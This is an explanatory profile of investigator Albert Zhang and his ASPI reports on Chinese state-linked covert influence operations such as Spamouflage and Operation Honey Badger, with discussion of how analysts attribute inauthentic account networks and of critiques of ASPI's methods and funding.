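# Albert Zhang: career and research on Chinese state-linked influence operations

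## Who Albert Zhang is and what the job at ASPI involved

Albert Zhang is an investigator at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, where he looks for actors in China who misuse artificial intelligence. He was previously an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, where he wrote or co-wrote reports on covert online influence operations linked to the Chinese state. *Albert Zhang*, a profile in the online staff directory The Org, lists him at ASPI from 2020 to 2024 and at OpenAI from November 2024. Some sources still call him an ASPI analyst.

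An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape what a target audience believes or does. It is covert when the people behind it hide who they are. The operations in Zhang's reports run mostly on social media, through inauthentic accounts, which misrepresent who runs them or why. For example, a profile might use a stranger's photograph and claim to belong to a nurse in Ohio. *Gaming public opinion* (Zhang, Hoja and Latimore, 2023) lists "information operations", "information warfare" and "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" as other names for much the same activity. The last is Meta's term for networks of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. One such network, Spamouflage, appears throughout Zhang's work. It is a large, long-running set of inauthentic accounts that favours the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and the security firm Mandiant calls it Dragonbridge.

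### Training and posts

If The Org's directory is right, Zhang studied mathematics and then law. An older version of its page *Albert Zhang* lists three degrees from the University of Melbourne: a Bachelor of Science in mathematical physics (2013 to 2015), a Master of Science in pure mathematics (2016 to 2018) and a Juris Doctor, a graduate law degree (2019 to 2020). It also lists Zhang as a tutor at the university from 2015 to 2019; a researcher at the Walter and Eliza Hall Institute, a medical research institute, from December 2016 to December 2018; and a researcher and research intern at the university's Ormond College in 2018 and 2019.

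The directory is the only source for Zhang's education. No degree is mentioned in the notes on Zhang that ASPI published beside articles and reports between 2022 and 2024, or in OpenAI's later speaker note. The employment history is better supported, because both employers have named Zhang as staff and APO's *Albert Zhang*, a listing in an Australian library of policy research, has ASPI credits going back to 2020. One of the earliest is unrelated to propaganda and covers the obstacles to moving Australia's national security agencies onto cloud computing. The month of the move to OpenAI also comes only from the directory.

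Descriptions of Zhang changed over the years, partly because the job changed and partly because ASPI renamed the unit. In April 2022 the author note under Open Forum's *Mapping the disinformation war*, a reprint of an ASPI article, called Zhang "a researcher" with interests in influence operations, disinformation, machine learning and emerging technologies. A year later, *Gaming public opinion* described Zhang as an analyst with ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre (ICPC). By November 2023 the unit had become the Cyber, Technology and Security Centre, which *Singing from the CCP's songsheet* (Ryan, Knight and Impiombato, 2023) lists as Ryan and Impiombato's affiliation. A reprint from January 2024 still describes Zhang as a researcher at the ICPC, probably because someone reused the old note.

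China Observers' *Albert Zhang*, an author page from 2024, describes him as an "analyst with ASPI specialising in cyber, technology and security matters". This wording closely matches the unit's new name, so it may not reflect his own specialism. The page's only article, from April 2024, is about China's use of foreign open-source software.

In the notice for an online talk in June 2026, OpenAI (2026) describes Zhang as a member of its Intelligence and Investigations staff who "focuses on identifying and disrupting the misuse of artificial intelligence" by threat actors in the People's Republic of China (PRC). It also credits Zhang with having "led influential research on the national security implications of emerging technology" at ASPI. This is an employer's praise in an event listing, and it emphasises technology, whereas most of the ASPI titles under Zhang's name are about propaganda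 and influence operations, with technology as the means. "Led" fits some of them better than others. Zhang is the lead author of *Gaming public opinion*, whose cover adds two colleagues after the word "with", but several earlier reports were joint work with a more senior colleague.

Other people share the name, and some work in fields close enough to Zhang's training to cause mistakes. The Org has a profile of another Albert Zhang, a quantitative researcher who has worked at the trading firm Optiver and at Scale AI. A computer-science bibliography lists papers under the name on a mathematical inequality, survival prediction in medicine, citations in Australian astronomy and AI models that grade pupils' drawings. Nothing on the page links these papers to the former ASPI analyst, though one or two might seem to fit Zhang's mathematics degree and connection to the medical institute.

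### ASPI and its cyber centre

The Australian Government founded ASPI in 2001 and owns it outright. According to ASPI's *2023-24 Annual Report* (2024), the Minister for Defence appoints the members of its governing council, including a nominee of the Leader of the Opposition. In June 2024 it had 67 staff, 52 of them in Canberra and five in Washington DC. ASPI calls itself independent and non-partisan, and its reports carry a disclaimer that they give the authors' personal views, not the government's position. ASPI's work on China has "attracted the ire of the Chinese government", according to Axios' *China-linked Twitter harassment targets female Asian journalists outside China* (2022).

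The ICPC was ASPI's unit for cyber security, new technologies and foreign interference. It had separate teams for areas including satellite analysis, surveillance, China, training courses for officials, and information operations and disinformation. Jacob Wallis headed the information operations and disinformation team in April 2022. An undated biography on the Australian Army Research Centre's *Jake Wallis* page describes Wallis as a lecturer at Charles Sturt University who studied online extremism. APO's *Jacob Wallis* lists at least four ASPI reports that are also credited to Zhang, so Wallis was a regular co-author as well as the head of the team.

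Tilla Hoja, who worked with Zhang on *Gaming public opinion*, was a researcher at the ICPC when the paper came out in April 2023. Hoja stayed after Zhang left. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), which Hoja co-wrote, lists Hoja as an analyst in the Cyber, Technology and Security Program, the ICPC's latest name.

For its first few years, ASPI's disinformation team worked largely with data from Twitter. When a platform removes a network of accounts that it believes a state controls, it sometimes gives researchers the accounts and their posts, known as a takedown dataset. On 19 August 2019, Twitter released one on a network that had worked against the protests in Hong Kong. Within weeks, before Zhang joined, ASPI published an analysis of it, *Tweeting Through the Great Firewall* (Uren, Thomas and Wallis, 2019). Twitter let the team see the data in advance for ASPI's follow-up,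 *Retweeting Through the Great Firewall* (2020), which is among Zhang's earliest credits.

The team also studied operations from countries other than China. In March 2022 it launched a website, *Understanding Global Disinformation and Information Operations*, based on its analysis of every dataset in Twitter's public archive, which covered operations from 17 countries. ASPI's *Funding and team* (2022) lists eight people on the project, including Wallis and Zhang. The team compared the datasets to see how each state's behaviour changed over time and how states differed. Russia-linked accounts, for instance, wrote about the United States far more than about anywhere else, while Iran-linked accounts wrote a lot about Pakistan, Palestine, Israel and Syria. In an article that Open Forum reprinted, Wallis, Zhang and their colleague Ingram Niblock argued that few research groups anywhere had the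 skills to handle the more complex data releases.

The same three authors noted that Twitter had signalled it would discontinue the archive. A year later, Zhang and colleagues reported that the last dataset on a network from the PRC had come out in October 2022. From then on, ASPI analysts had to find more of the networks themselves as well as analyse them.

### How an analyst investigates a covert network

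An analyst outside the platforms can see only what an account shows publicly: its name and photograph, the date it joined, what it posts and when, and whose posts it repeats. Only the company has the login records and network addresses that would often settle who runs the account, so the analyst has to infer this from the public traces. The field also has little settled practice for doing so. *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022), a Carnegie Endowment guide, started from the observation that researchers needed to understand standards better.

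The search normally begins with something already known, such as a takedown dataset, whose accounts the platform has already linked, or a slogan that state media have started to push. *Gaming public opinion* tracked a new line of official Chinese messaging across English- and Chinese-language platforms. The researchers collected posts partly by hand and partly through Meltwater, a commercial service that searches social media for chosen terms. They then sorted and graphed the data in the programming language R and ran machine-learning software on the images. Much of this would be familiar to a mathematician, but the work also requires someone to read the posts.

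After collecting suspect accounts, the analyst compares them. The analyst checks whether they joined within the same few days, whether they post the same sentences, links or pictures, and whether they write in simplified Chinese characters, as on the mainland, or in the traditional ones used in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Posting times can also be revealing. In three China-linked networks that Twitter removed in 2019 and 2020, posts followed the Chinese working day, peaking at 10 am and dipping at lunchtime, around noon. This pattern is even odder because China blocks Twitter for most of its population.

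Each of these signs has an innocent explanation, which the analyst has to test next. Accounts that post during Beijing office hours could be run from Taipei, Manila, Singapore or Perth, which are in the same time zone. People who share the same links may simply agree with each other. Accounts created at the same time may have come from a dealer who sells to anybody. Stronger evidence is hard to explain as coincidence, such as the same accounts appearing in an earlier campaign on an unrelated subject.

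In an invented example, a company plans an undersea cable to a Pacific island, and within a week sixty accounts are posting that the cable will poison the reef. Forty-one of them joined during the same three days in March. Their profiles list Canada as their location, but they post on weekdays from nine to six Beijing time, pause at noon, and use Chinese punctuation marks in English sentences. This evidence is only suggestive. The analyst then finds that twelve of the forty-one had posted a set of cartoons the year before, within minutes of accounts in a takedown dataset that the platform had traced to China. A careful analyst would now call it very likely that one operator runs the forty-one, and likely that the operator belongs to the older network. The analyst would exclude the other nineteen accounts, which may belong to islanders who dislike the cable. The analyst still wouldn't know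 which office in China, if any, gave the order.

That judgement, with its stated level of confidence, is an attribution. It involves several claims, usually with less confidence in each than in the one before: that the accounts work together, that they belong to a known network, that a state backs the network, and that a particular agency of that state runs it. For the claim of state backing, ASPI relied heavily on the platforms. In 2019 Twitter announced that it had "reliable evidence" of a state-backed operation, and Meta announced that it had found links to individuals associated with the Chinese government. When ASPI later linked new accounts to Spamouflage, it relied on those findings, including any mistakes in them. According to an article on ASPI's own commentary site, The Strategist, high-confidence attribution "isn't always possible" from Twitter's datasets.

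The Strategist's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* describes accounts that attacked Taiwan's ruling party before the January 2024 election. Open Forum reprinted the article as *Spamouflage*, with Zhang's author note. The accounts tended to post between 9 am and 9 pm Beijing time, but Taiwan is in the same time zone, so their hours are weak evidence of a link to mainland China. Their part in earlier Spamouflage campaigns against a Chinese virologist and an exiled businessman is stronger evidence. They also spread a long document smearing Taiwan's outgoing president. Its metadata (the hidden information that software stores in a file) pointed to a Chinese word processor that, according to the article, few people use outside the mainland.

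The article describes the accounts as "very likely" linked to Spamouflage, but its opening calls the same link only "likely", and it doesn't give a probability for either term. It also uses "likely" for a second network, because almost all of that network's accounts on X (formerly Twitter) had retweeted an account that Meta had earlier identified as part of a China-based operation. That connection is real but weaker, since anyone can retweet.

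Zhang and colleagues acknowledged another weakness, which was that their picture of Chinese operations depended on what platforms and other researchers had already published. Better-disguised operations had probably escaped everyone, so they concluded that their assessments of the CCP's capabilities were "probably underestimates". That is fair with regard to missed operations, but the method can also overcount. Because it looks for accounts resembling known ones, it will sometimes flag a sincere person who happens to post the same things at the same hours, and it is hard to tell from outside the platform how often this happens.

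## Reports on the pandemic, the BBC and Xinjiang, 2020 to early 2022

APO lists ten ASPI titles under Zhang's name from 2020 to early 2022. Nine are about online manipulation, and the other, *National security agencies and the cloud* (2020), is about cloud computing. The first manipulation reports covered hidden accounts that Twitter had already caught, but later ones dealt more with people working openly, such as diplomats, state broadcasters and YouTubers.

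APO also credits Wallis on five of the ten: the reports on the BBC, on fringe media and Xinjiang, on influence for hire and on the #StopXinjiangRumors hashtag, and the 2022 paper on global disinformation. It is hard to tell who led the work. One notice for the BBC report lists Wallis first in the byline but Zhang first in the summary beneath it.

### The June 2020 Twitter data

*Retweeting Through the Great Firewall* had a larger team. Its authors included Zhang, Tom Uren and, according to APO's *Alex Pascoe*, Pascoe, while Wallis explained the findings to the press. The data came from a network that Twitter (2020) removed that June and attributed to the PRC. The network's 23,750 core accounts posted 348,608 tweets between January 2018 and 17 April 2020, or about 15 each. Around 150,000 more accounts existed mainly to retweet the core and inflate its engagement figures. Twitter removed those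 too but left them out of the public dataset, so outside researchers couldn't examine most of the accounts that spread the core's tweets.

The tweets were mostly in Chinese and aimed at readers in Hong Kong and the wider diaspora. About a third were about Hong Kong, and these attacked the protest movement. Others smeared Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire living in exile in the United States, and a smaller share dealt with Covid-19 and Taiwan. In the South China Morning Post's *Twitter removes 23,750 China-linked accounts for spreading disinformation*, Wallis said the wording looked like the work of Mandarin speakers trying to translate into Cantonese.

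The link to the Chinese state rested on two kinds of evidence, and Twitter held the technical kind. China blocks Twitter, but some accounts in the network the company exposed in 2019 had connected from specific unblocked internet addresses in mainland China, which suggests official permission. Twitter found that the 2020 network's technical links were consistent with that earlier activity, but it published no details.

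ASPI's own evidence came from the accounts' behaviour. Besides keeping Beijing office hours, they posted less at weekends, according to The Strategist's *Twitter data shows China using fake accounts to spread propaganda* (2020). ChinaTalk's *China's Hopeless Twitter Influence Operations*, an outside reanalysis of the public data, found the same pattern and sharp dips on Chinese holidays. It also noted that most of the Hong Kong protests in autumn 2019 took place at weekends. The weekend drop is therefore stronger evidence than office hours alone, because people in Hong Kong or Perth, which share Beijing's time zone, would presumably have posted on Saturdays if they cared about the protests.

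Still, activity that follows a working week suggests paid staff but doesn't show who pays them. ASPI acknowledged that a confident attribution also needs technical signals, that governments can hire contractors to hide their involvement, and that sincere Chinese patriots sometimes behave much like a state network. ChinaTalk's main reservation was that everyone had to take Twitter's word for how it chose the accounts. *Sockpuppets Spin COVID Yarns* (Miller, Molter and colleagues, 2020), a parallel Stanford Internet Observatory study of the network's topics and tactics, doesn't remove that problem because it used the same dataset and also started from Twitter's attribution.

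*Retweeting* also used the removed accounts as a guide to activity outside the dataset. It concluded that the operation was still running and had turned to the protests in the United States, likening the US government's response to the suppression of protest in Hong Kong. This part of the attribution is weaker because it depends on the newer activity resembling the old.

The accounts had almost no audience. Of the core accounts, 78.5% had no followers and 95% had fewer than eight. ChinaTalk reported that 98.22% of the tweets got no likes or retweets, and that fewer than 100 got more than ten retweets. The most successful tweet, which praised the Hong Kong police, had about 4,000 likes but no retweets, which makes even the likes look suspicious. Wallis thought the operator's persistence mattered more than its failure, because it showed a determination to manipulate social media at scale. ChinaTalk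 blamed the failure on incompetence, particularly that of writers who had to stick to official talking points.

### Pandemic stories and the campaign against the BBC

ASPI also ran a series on Covid-19 disinformation in 2020, and Zhang is credited on two of its reports. One covered accounts on several platforms that relied heavily on automation and disparaged the United States. ASPI described this activity as "broadly in alignment" with the PRC's political goals, which falls well short of attributing the posts to the PRC. The other report tracked false vaccine stories that emerged from pro-Russian media in eastern Ukraine the day after Russia announced plans to mass-produce its own vaccine.

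In March 2021 Zhang's research turned from hidden accounts to official ones. A month earlier the BBC had broadcast allegations of systematic rape in the detention camps of Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority, live. China's Foreign Ministry denied the allegations and accused the BBC of a "false report", according to BloombergQuint's *China’s BBC Attacks Show Growing Sophistication in Propaganda, Report Says*. Wallis and Zhang (2021) studied the online response in *Trigger warning* and found that diplomats, state media, pro-CCP influencers and patriotic trolls all took part.

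Wallis and Zhang counted 253 mentions of the BBC by 48 Twitter accounts belonging to Chinese diplomats and state media from the start of 2021 to mid-February, and 161 mentions by 33 such accounts on Facebook, the NZ Herald reported. State media also paid Facebook to promote some of their posts. Besides these official accounts, Wallis and Zhang identified a pro-CCP Twitter network that had earlier spread conspiracy theories about the origin of the coronavirus. Hostile engagement with the BBC peaked on the same days as the official posts, which they called a "critically important multiplier effect".

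The official accounts carry their owners' names, so attributing them takes no investigation. The volume was modest, at about five mentions per account over roughly six weeks. The shared peaks fit a coordinated campaign, but diplomats and ordinary nationalists angry about the same broadcast would also have posted on the same days. The BBC stood by its reporting.

### Xinjiang: fringe media, contractors and influencers

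*Strange bedfellows on Xinjiang*, which followed within weeks, also covered outlets that are neither Chinese nor official. Its best-known figure is about The Grayzone, a website that disputes the evidence of abuses in Xinjiang. According to The Strategist's *China's disinformation on Xinjiang is political warfare, not diplomacy* (2021), Chinese state media cited the site at least 313 times between December 2019 and February 2021, or about 21 times a month. ASPI described this as propaganda "laundered" through Western voices. The count shows that state media found The Grayzone useful, but it is not evidence that anyone in China directed or paid the site. ASPI also had a stake in the dispute, since its researchers had helped document the abuses that The Grayzone disputed.

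The same report named a contractor, Changyu Culture, a Xinjiang-based company that made videos for the authorities presenting a happy picture of Uyghur life. Fake accounts spread the videos on US platforms. ASPI linked the company to the United Front Work Department, the CCP body that cultivates support outside the party. *Influence for hire* (2021) then looked at the trade in paid influence more broadly, with case studies from the Philippines, Indonesia, Taiwan and Australia. This trade complicates attribution because if one dealer sells accounts to a government and a casino, the two sets will look related even though the buyers are unconnected.

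Changyu Culture came up again in December 2021, when Twitter announced that it had removed two networks that defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang. Stanford Internet Observatory's *China's Fake Twitter Accounts Are Tweeting Into the Void* puts them at 2,048 and 112 accounts. Twitter attributed the larger network to the Chinese government in general and the smaller one to Changyu Culture, acting for Xinjiang's regional government. Zhang and Wallis had early access to the data for their report *#StopXinjiang rumours*. The accounts posted in several languages, and some had previously specialised in pornography and Korean soap operas. The smaller network relied on videos in which Uyghurs apparently described their contented lives.

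This was the most specific attribution in the early reports. Normally Twitter identified the culprit and ASPI built on that, but The Strategist's *#StopXinjiangRumors* (2021) explains that ASPI found the connection between these accounts and the company, which then became "an important element" in Twitter's own attribution. Because Twitter relied partly on ASPI's finding, its announcement can't serve as independent confirmation of ASPI's work.

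Engagement was again very low, as the Stanford title suggests. Zhang and Wallis suggested this may be because party bodies compete to show loyalty and judge campaigns by their ideological value rather than their effect on readers. A regional propaganda office could then count a campaign as a success even if nobody abroad saw it. They based this explanation on party documents and the pattern of activity.

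*Borrowing mouths to speak on Xinjiang* examined how the CCP uses foreign social media influencers whose videos fit its account of the region. Wallis isn't among the authors in APO's listing. According to *China is using Western social media influencers to spread its Xinjiang narrative* in The Strategist, state media and diplomats shared the videos on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and the Foreign Ministry used them in its briefings. The influencers have real audiences, show their faces and may believe what they say, so their accounts aren't inauthentic. This kind of operation is covert only if it hides an arrangement such as payment or a paid trip. ChinaTalk had already reported that two YouTubers who left China said organisations there had offered them money to soften their criticism.

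### The 2022 website and objections to its method

In 2022, the team published a website on Twitter's archive, *Understanding Global Disinformation and Information Operations*, and a companion paper of the same name. The site's page on China covers four datasets with 28,991 accounts and almost 2.2 million tweets. The team judged that very few of these accounts had significant organic reach.

The main technical problem was that the data mixed years of advertising with a few weeks of political tweets, because many accounts had belonged to spammers before the operators bought, stole or repurposed them. According to ASPI's methodology page, the team therefore kept only the tweets from the 90 days before each account's final post. It had also tried 180 and 365 days, but samples showed that 90 gave the highest share of relevant political tweets, while a shorter window left too little to analyse.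 Software then picked out place names so that the site could show which countries each operation's tweets mentioned. ASPI acknowledged that the filter couldn't remove advertising that an account posted during its political phase.

The Australian Citizens Party, a small party that opposes ASPI's stance on China, attacked this method in August 2023. The party had a grievance against ASPI, whose analysts had reported a month earlier that Chinese-linked accounts were promoting the party's views. It noted that the most-shared links in the China data included a British hamper company and a relationship-advice site, and asked whether these were state operations.

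The party is right that advertising contaminates the site's rankings of links and hashtags. But it conflates two of ASPI's statements. It presents ASPI's remark that junk made important content "difficult to identify" as a flaw in the result, but the remark described the raw data, before the filter. The hampers don't show that the accounts were innocent either. ChinaTalk found that accounts in the 2019 data had posted heavily in Indonesian in 2016 and 2017, then switched to English and Chinese and to the subject of Hong Kong, while their posting times moved towards Beijing working hours. One would expect this pattern if the accounts had changed hands.

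A more serious objection is that ASPI couldn't check Twitter's attributions. The Australian broadcaster SBS had reported in 2019 that ASPI could not fully verify that the first Hong Kong network was state-sponsored. The same limit applies to the whole website, which also covers only the accounts that Twitter caught and chose to publish. Wallis, Zhang and Niblock named Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, China and Venezuela as the most prolific states on that basis, so a government that hid its accounts better would rank lower.

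Starting from accounts that a platform has already removed also gives little indication of how much they matter in any given debate. In *Tweet dreams*, Whelan-Shamy, Graham and colleagues (2022) started from the debates instead. They collected 54,441 tweets from mid-2020, when China and Australia were quarrelling over the origins of Covid-19, and 14,927 replies to a Chinese official's tweet about Australian soldiers in Afghanistan. They then searched for groups of accounts that repeatedly posted the same thing within 60 seconds of each other. Only 30 pro-China accounts, some of them apparently automated, were active in both sets. They found no evidence of a major state-backed campaign, and inauthentic activity against China was often larger than activity supporting it.

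This doesn't contradict *Retweeting*, which studied a network aimed mainly at Chinese speakers. By ChinaTalk's count, none of the network's accounts claimed to be in Australia or New Zealand. But it is evidence against assuming that every dispute with Beijing will probably attract a large covert campaign. Whelan-Shamy and colleagues warned that overstating Chinese interference itself harms national security.

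### Who pays for ASPI

ASPI's critics also point to its funding, most of which comes from governments. ASPI (2025) reported A$4 million in core funding from the Australian Department of Defence in 2023–24, or 32.8% of its revenue. Other federal agencies provided 28.8%, overseas government agencies 14.1% (about A$1.7 million) and the private sector 6.4%. The Department of Defence (2026) lists an A$45.1 million grant to ASPI for the nine years to August 2027, an average of about A$5 million a year.

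The Citizens Party argues that this money pays for hostility to China. It notes that the US State Department funded both the 2022 website and *Gaming public opinion*, and says that Twitter paid ASPI to analyse removed accounts.

ASPI replies that having a range of funders protects it from undue influence, and that internal and external reviewers check its work. It also told a Senate committee in an opening statement that it was one of the few think tanks to disclose all its funding sources in an annual report. Disclosure lets readers look for bias but doesn't prevent it. Outsiders also can't easily judge the review process, because the external reviewers of *Gaming public opinion* were anonymous people from industry and government.

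The funding doesn't change when an account posted or how many followers it had. Twitter published the data, and ChinaTalk's writer reproduced the working-hours pattern in a first attempt at data science. Funding could more plausibly affect what ASPI chooses to study and how strongly it words its conclusions. Six of Zhang's ten titles from this period are about China, which could reflect the sponsors' interests, the available data, or the amount of Chinese activity there was to find. The objections about unverifiable attributions and leftover advertising would apply no matter who funded the work.

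ASPI's funding has since become less secure. In 2025 the US government froze its money for ASPI. In Australia, an independent review by Peter Varghese recommended that think tanks such as ASPI compete for government grants from 2027. According to ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025), the review praised ASPI's work on subjects including China and human rights, but recommended that the Defence Department, ASPI's largest funder, have an observer on ASPI's governing council.

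## Measuring impact and tracing the Spamouflage network, 2022 to 2023

In July 2022 Zhang and Tilla Hoja turned from studying what covert accounts did to the harder question of whether CCP propaganda works. In their 39-page paper, *Assessing the impact of CCP information operations related to Xinjiang*, they looked for impact in online engagement, the tone of news coverage, government statements at the UN Human Rights Council, and companies' responses to Chinese consumer backlashes over forced labour. The data included 613,301 Facebook posts, about 6.8 million tweets and retweets, and 494,710 news articles in more than 65 languages, according to The Strategist's *China’s information operations are silencing and influencing global audiences on Xinjiang* (2022).

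Chinese state media and diplomats wrote 60.3% of the 400 Facebook posts with the most interactions, but only 5.5% of the top 1,000 tweets. However, their Facebook posts drew fewer comments than other posts with a similar number of interactions, and Zhang and Hoja suggested that fake accounts might be inflating the totals. If so, the 60.3% partly measures the operation's own activity. Even a genuine like doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the person may have agreed already. To measure a change of opinion, researchers would need to know what people thought before and after seeing the posts, or compare them with similar people who never saw them.

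In Radio Free Asia's *China exploits US social media to push its own Xinjiang narratives*, Zhang said the operations were "successfully silencing people in the world", including governments and companies. To support this claim, its boldest, the paper noted that only two of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, Albania and Turkey, had condemned China's policies in Xinjiang. But a government may also keep quiet to protect trade with China or to avoid questions about its own prisons, and might have done so even if nobody in the country had seen the posts.

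Tambe and Friedman (2022), in *Chinese state media Facebook ads are linked to changes in news coverage*, came closer to testing for an effect. They found that greater exposure to the ads in a country was linked to changes in its news coverage of China. They wrote that one possible explanation is that the ads help Chinese state media set the agenda for other outlets. Those ads were overt, though, so the result is not evidence that fake accounts work.

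### The campaign against Lynas

In June 2022 Zhang published, as sole author, *The CCP’s information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas*, about a campaign with a much narrower target. Lynas Rare Earths, a mining company, was then the only significant producer outside China of rare earths, the metals used in electric vehicles, solar panels and weapons. Zhang (2022) described a network of inauthentic accounts that had been attacking the company since at least March. Most posed as Western women. They accused Lynas of polluting the area around its Malaysian refinery, told investors not to buy its shares, and posted more often after it announced a US$120 million Pentagon contract for a plant in Texas.

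The accounts mixed real events with false ones. Malaysians had protested against the refinery in 2019, and one account combined a photograph of the protesters with pictures of a sick child in Guatemala and of arsenic poisoning from 2009. In May 2022, another account invited people to protests that had been planned for 2019. The operators also replied to tweets that tagged Mark Lynas, an environmental writer with no connection to the company.

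Zhang judged that the accounts "likely" belonged to the network that ASPI had tracked since 2019. The accounts had previously smeared the Chinese virologist Yan Limeng, reused profile pictures from suspended accounts, and posted in a similar pattern. Mandiant found the campaign at about the same time and also attributed it to Spamouflage, in an account published by HSToday. According to Mining Weekly's *China-linked bots attacking rare earths producer ‘every day’*, Zhang had monitored the group separately, which makes it more likely that the accounts belonged to one network. Mandiant described the network only as "pro-People's Republic of China", while Zhang called it a CCP operation. Zhang's article pointed to Twitter's 2019 attribution for the state's role.

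Zhang acknowledged that interactions were low on every platform. One post got 126 likes, possibly from other fake accounts, and one investment account expressed shock at the pollution claims. In *A Beijing-Backed Information Campaign Targets the Western Rare Earth Industry* (2022), RANE judged the impact negligible but thought China might use the tactic more in future. By then, the network had moved on to targeting a Canadian and an American rare earths company.

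Zhang also worked on *Suppressing the truth and spreading lies* (2022), a joint ASPI report about CCP influence on the information environment in Solomon Islands.

### Gaming public opinion and Operation Honey Badger

In *Gaming public opinion*, Zhang, Hoja and Jasmine Latimore, a former ASPI research intern, reviewed 51 public reports on CCP-linked operations and presented a new case. Since mid-2021, inauthentic accounts had been accusing the CIA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) of irresponsibly hacking China and other countries. ASPI said it couldn't verify the accusations, but many posts repeated real details about US surveillance that Edward Snowden had leaked.

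Zhang and colleagues named the campaign Operation Honey Badger after a spreadsheet that an operator revealed by mistake. One account posted a screenshot with an open browser tab showing the spreadsheet's title, which included that name and the words "diffusion work report". The title began with "XX", which Chinese official templates often use as a placeholder for a city's name, so the researchers thought units in several cities might be sharing the work.

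They collected about 4,000 posts from 2022. Of these, 3,560 were tweets, and the rest came from web forums, Reddit, blogs, Facebook and Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. They described the campaign as "large-scale", but the collected posts average only about 11 a day. Posting peaked just after 23 February 2022, when Pangu Lab, a team affiliated with the Chinese cybersecurity company Qi An Xin, published a report accusing a group linked to the NSA of hacking.

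The link to Spamouflage is well supported. Some of the accounts had earlier harassed journalists of Asian descent or attacked Yan Limeng and Guo Wengui, and the images resembled those in previous campaigns.

The evidence of coordination with Chinese officials is weaker. Diplomats and government accounts tweeted or retweeted about US hacking at least 103 times in 2022, but they could have done so without any contact with the fake accounts. In its main example, the report describes a state media account as repeating a tweet from a fake account, but the times below the screenshots show that the state media account posted first, at 3:38 pm, and the fake one at 4:32 pm.

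#### The trail to Yancheng

In the most original part of the investigation, the researchers searched Chinese platforms for a screenshot of an article about American wiretapping that Spamouflage had posted on Twitter. They found more than 200 other accounts that they could confidently link to the network. The big Chinese platforms had displayed users' locations, based on their IP addresses, since early 2022. Many of the accounts were in Jiangsu, a coastal province north of Shanghai, including some in the city of Yancheng.

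One account revealed its location by using Weibo's check-in function. The operator of another, on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, hadn't deleted its personal history, which included a comment that Yancheng was "still my hometown". An account on the news platform Toutiao had posted six articles, all about US surveillance, and followed only the Yancheng traffic police. Another followed only China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, and a police newspaper. ASPI gave The Washington Post a list of Weibo accounts. The newspaper's reporters found that one used an apparent selfie of a police officer as its profile picture, and another had a photograph of a police station in Yancheng.

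Together these clues make it plausible that some operators lived in Yancheng and had some connection with the police. Each clue is weak on its own, since people can follow the traffic police for many reasons. The posts that the researchers located with other tools also came from several cities: eight from Yancheng, eight from Nanjing, seven from Zhenjiang and five from Beijing.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked the evidence to say "with full confidence" that Yancheng's police or people affiliated with the ministry directly operated the accounts. They judged it "possible" that some operators belonged to the city's Public Security Bureau, and said that public security bureaus in general were "probably" among the key actors behind Spamouflage. They thought it unlikely that police officers were running all the accounts themselves. It seemed more plausible to them that the work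 was done by paid commentators for the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, or by a commercial firm.

The Strategist article announcing the report, *CCP’s increasingly sophisticated cyber-enabled influence operation* (2023), used the stronger word "likely", but applied it to three possibilities taken together: the operators were affiliated with the Yancheng bureau, were affiliated with the ministry, or were commentators hired by the regulator. The evidence does not support applying "likely" to the Yancheng police alone.

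#### Other agencies and Qi An Xin

The report also names several other bodies as likely to run covert operations, including the army's Strategic Support Force, the Ministry of State Security and the Central Propaganda Department. This part draws largely on earlier research. For example, Meta had linked individuals in Fujian province to a 2020 network that supported the Philippine president. Zhang and colleagues suggested only that a psychological warfare unit based in Fujian "could have potentially" been responsible.

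The researchers were similarly tentative about Qi An Xin, which they thought "may be supporting" Honey Badger. The company had signed a cooperation agreement with Yancheng's police under its former name, and it stood to gain if foreign governments came to fear American hackers. The most direct clue was that a fake account had posted a chart from Pangu Lab's report with a different layout and a dark border down one side. The image might have come from the chart's creators before publication, but the researchers also suggested that the operator had pasted the chart into a word processor and taken a screenshot. The agreement and the motive are consistent with the company's involvement but don't prove it.

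To look for a connection to state hackers, the researchers also sent six Reddit accounts web links that recorded the IP address of anyone who opened them. They logged 24 addresses, almost all belonging to proxy services that hide the user's location. Somebody had used one of the addresses in 2021 to scan for a software flaw that the Chinese hacking group APT41 also exploited, but ASPI couldn't connect the address to the group. One visit came from a program labelled "Spider_Bot", so some visitors may have been automated web crawlers.

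#### What ASPI wanted governments and platforms to do

The report made seven recommendations. Its most unusual idea was for platforms to hide engagement figures from suspicious accounts, so that operators couldn't tell which posts worked. Platforms could also hide official accounts' engagement figures from the public if the accounts belonged to countries that block Western social media. They could help each other find networks by sharing known operators' email and internet addresses in scrambled form, which would allow matching without revealing anyone's identity.

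Zhang and colleagues recommended that governments treat social media as critical infrastructure, consider making platforms disclose state-backed operations, and publicly name those responsible. They also wanted allies to share more intelligence and to set up a research centre on such threats in the Indo-Pacific. More controversially, they suggested that Australia could give its authorities access to data about inauthentic accounts, under independent oversight.

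Hiding engagement figures would hurt only operators who care about them. The report cites evidence that some do, a tender in which Hangzhou's propaganda department asked contractors for 800,000 more followers within a year. But Zhang and Wallis had suggested in 2021 that party bodies judged campaigns by their ideological value. If so, losing the figures would matter little to them. Different offices may judge campaigns differently. The Hangzhou Twitter account also seemed to have fake followers, so its managers may already have been working from misleading figures.

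### Australian politics and the casino accounts

In July 2023 Zhang and Danielle Cave, a director at ASPI, published two articles on a network they judged "likely" to be part of a CCP campaign. *China's cyber interference narrows in on Australian politics and policy* (Zhang and Cave 2023) described accounts that posted about bank closures, mortgage stress, sexual misconduct in parliament and the coming referendum on an Indigenous advisory body, the "Voice". Some accounts copied real Australians' tweets. More than 70 others impersonated ASPI itself. This gave Zhang and Cave a close view of the campaign but also made them an interested party.

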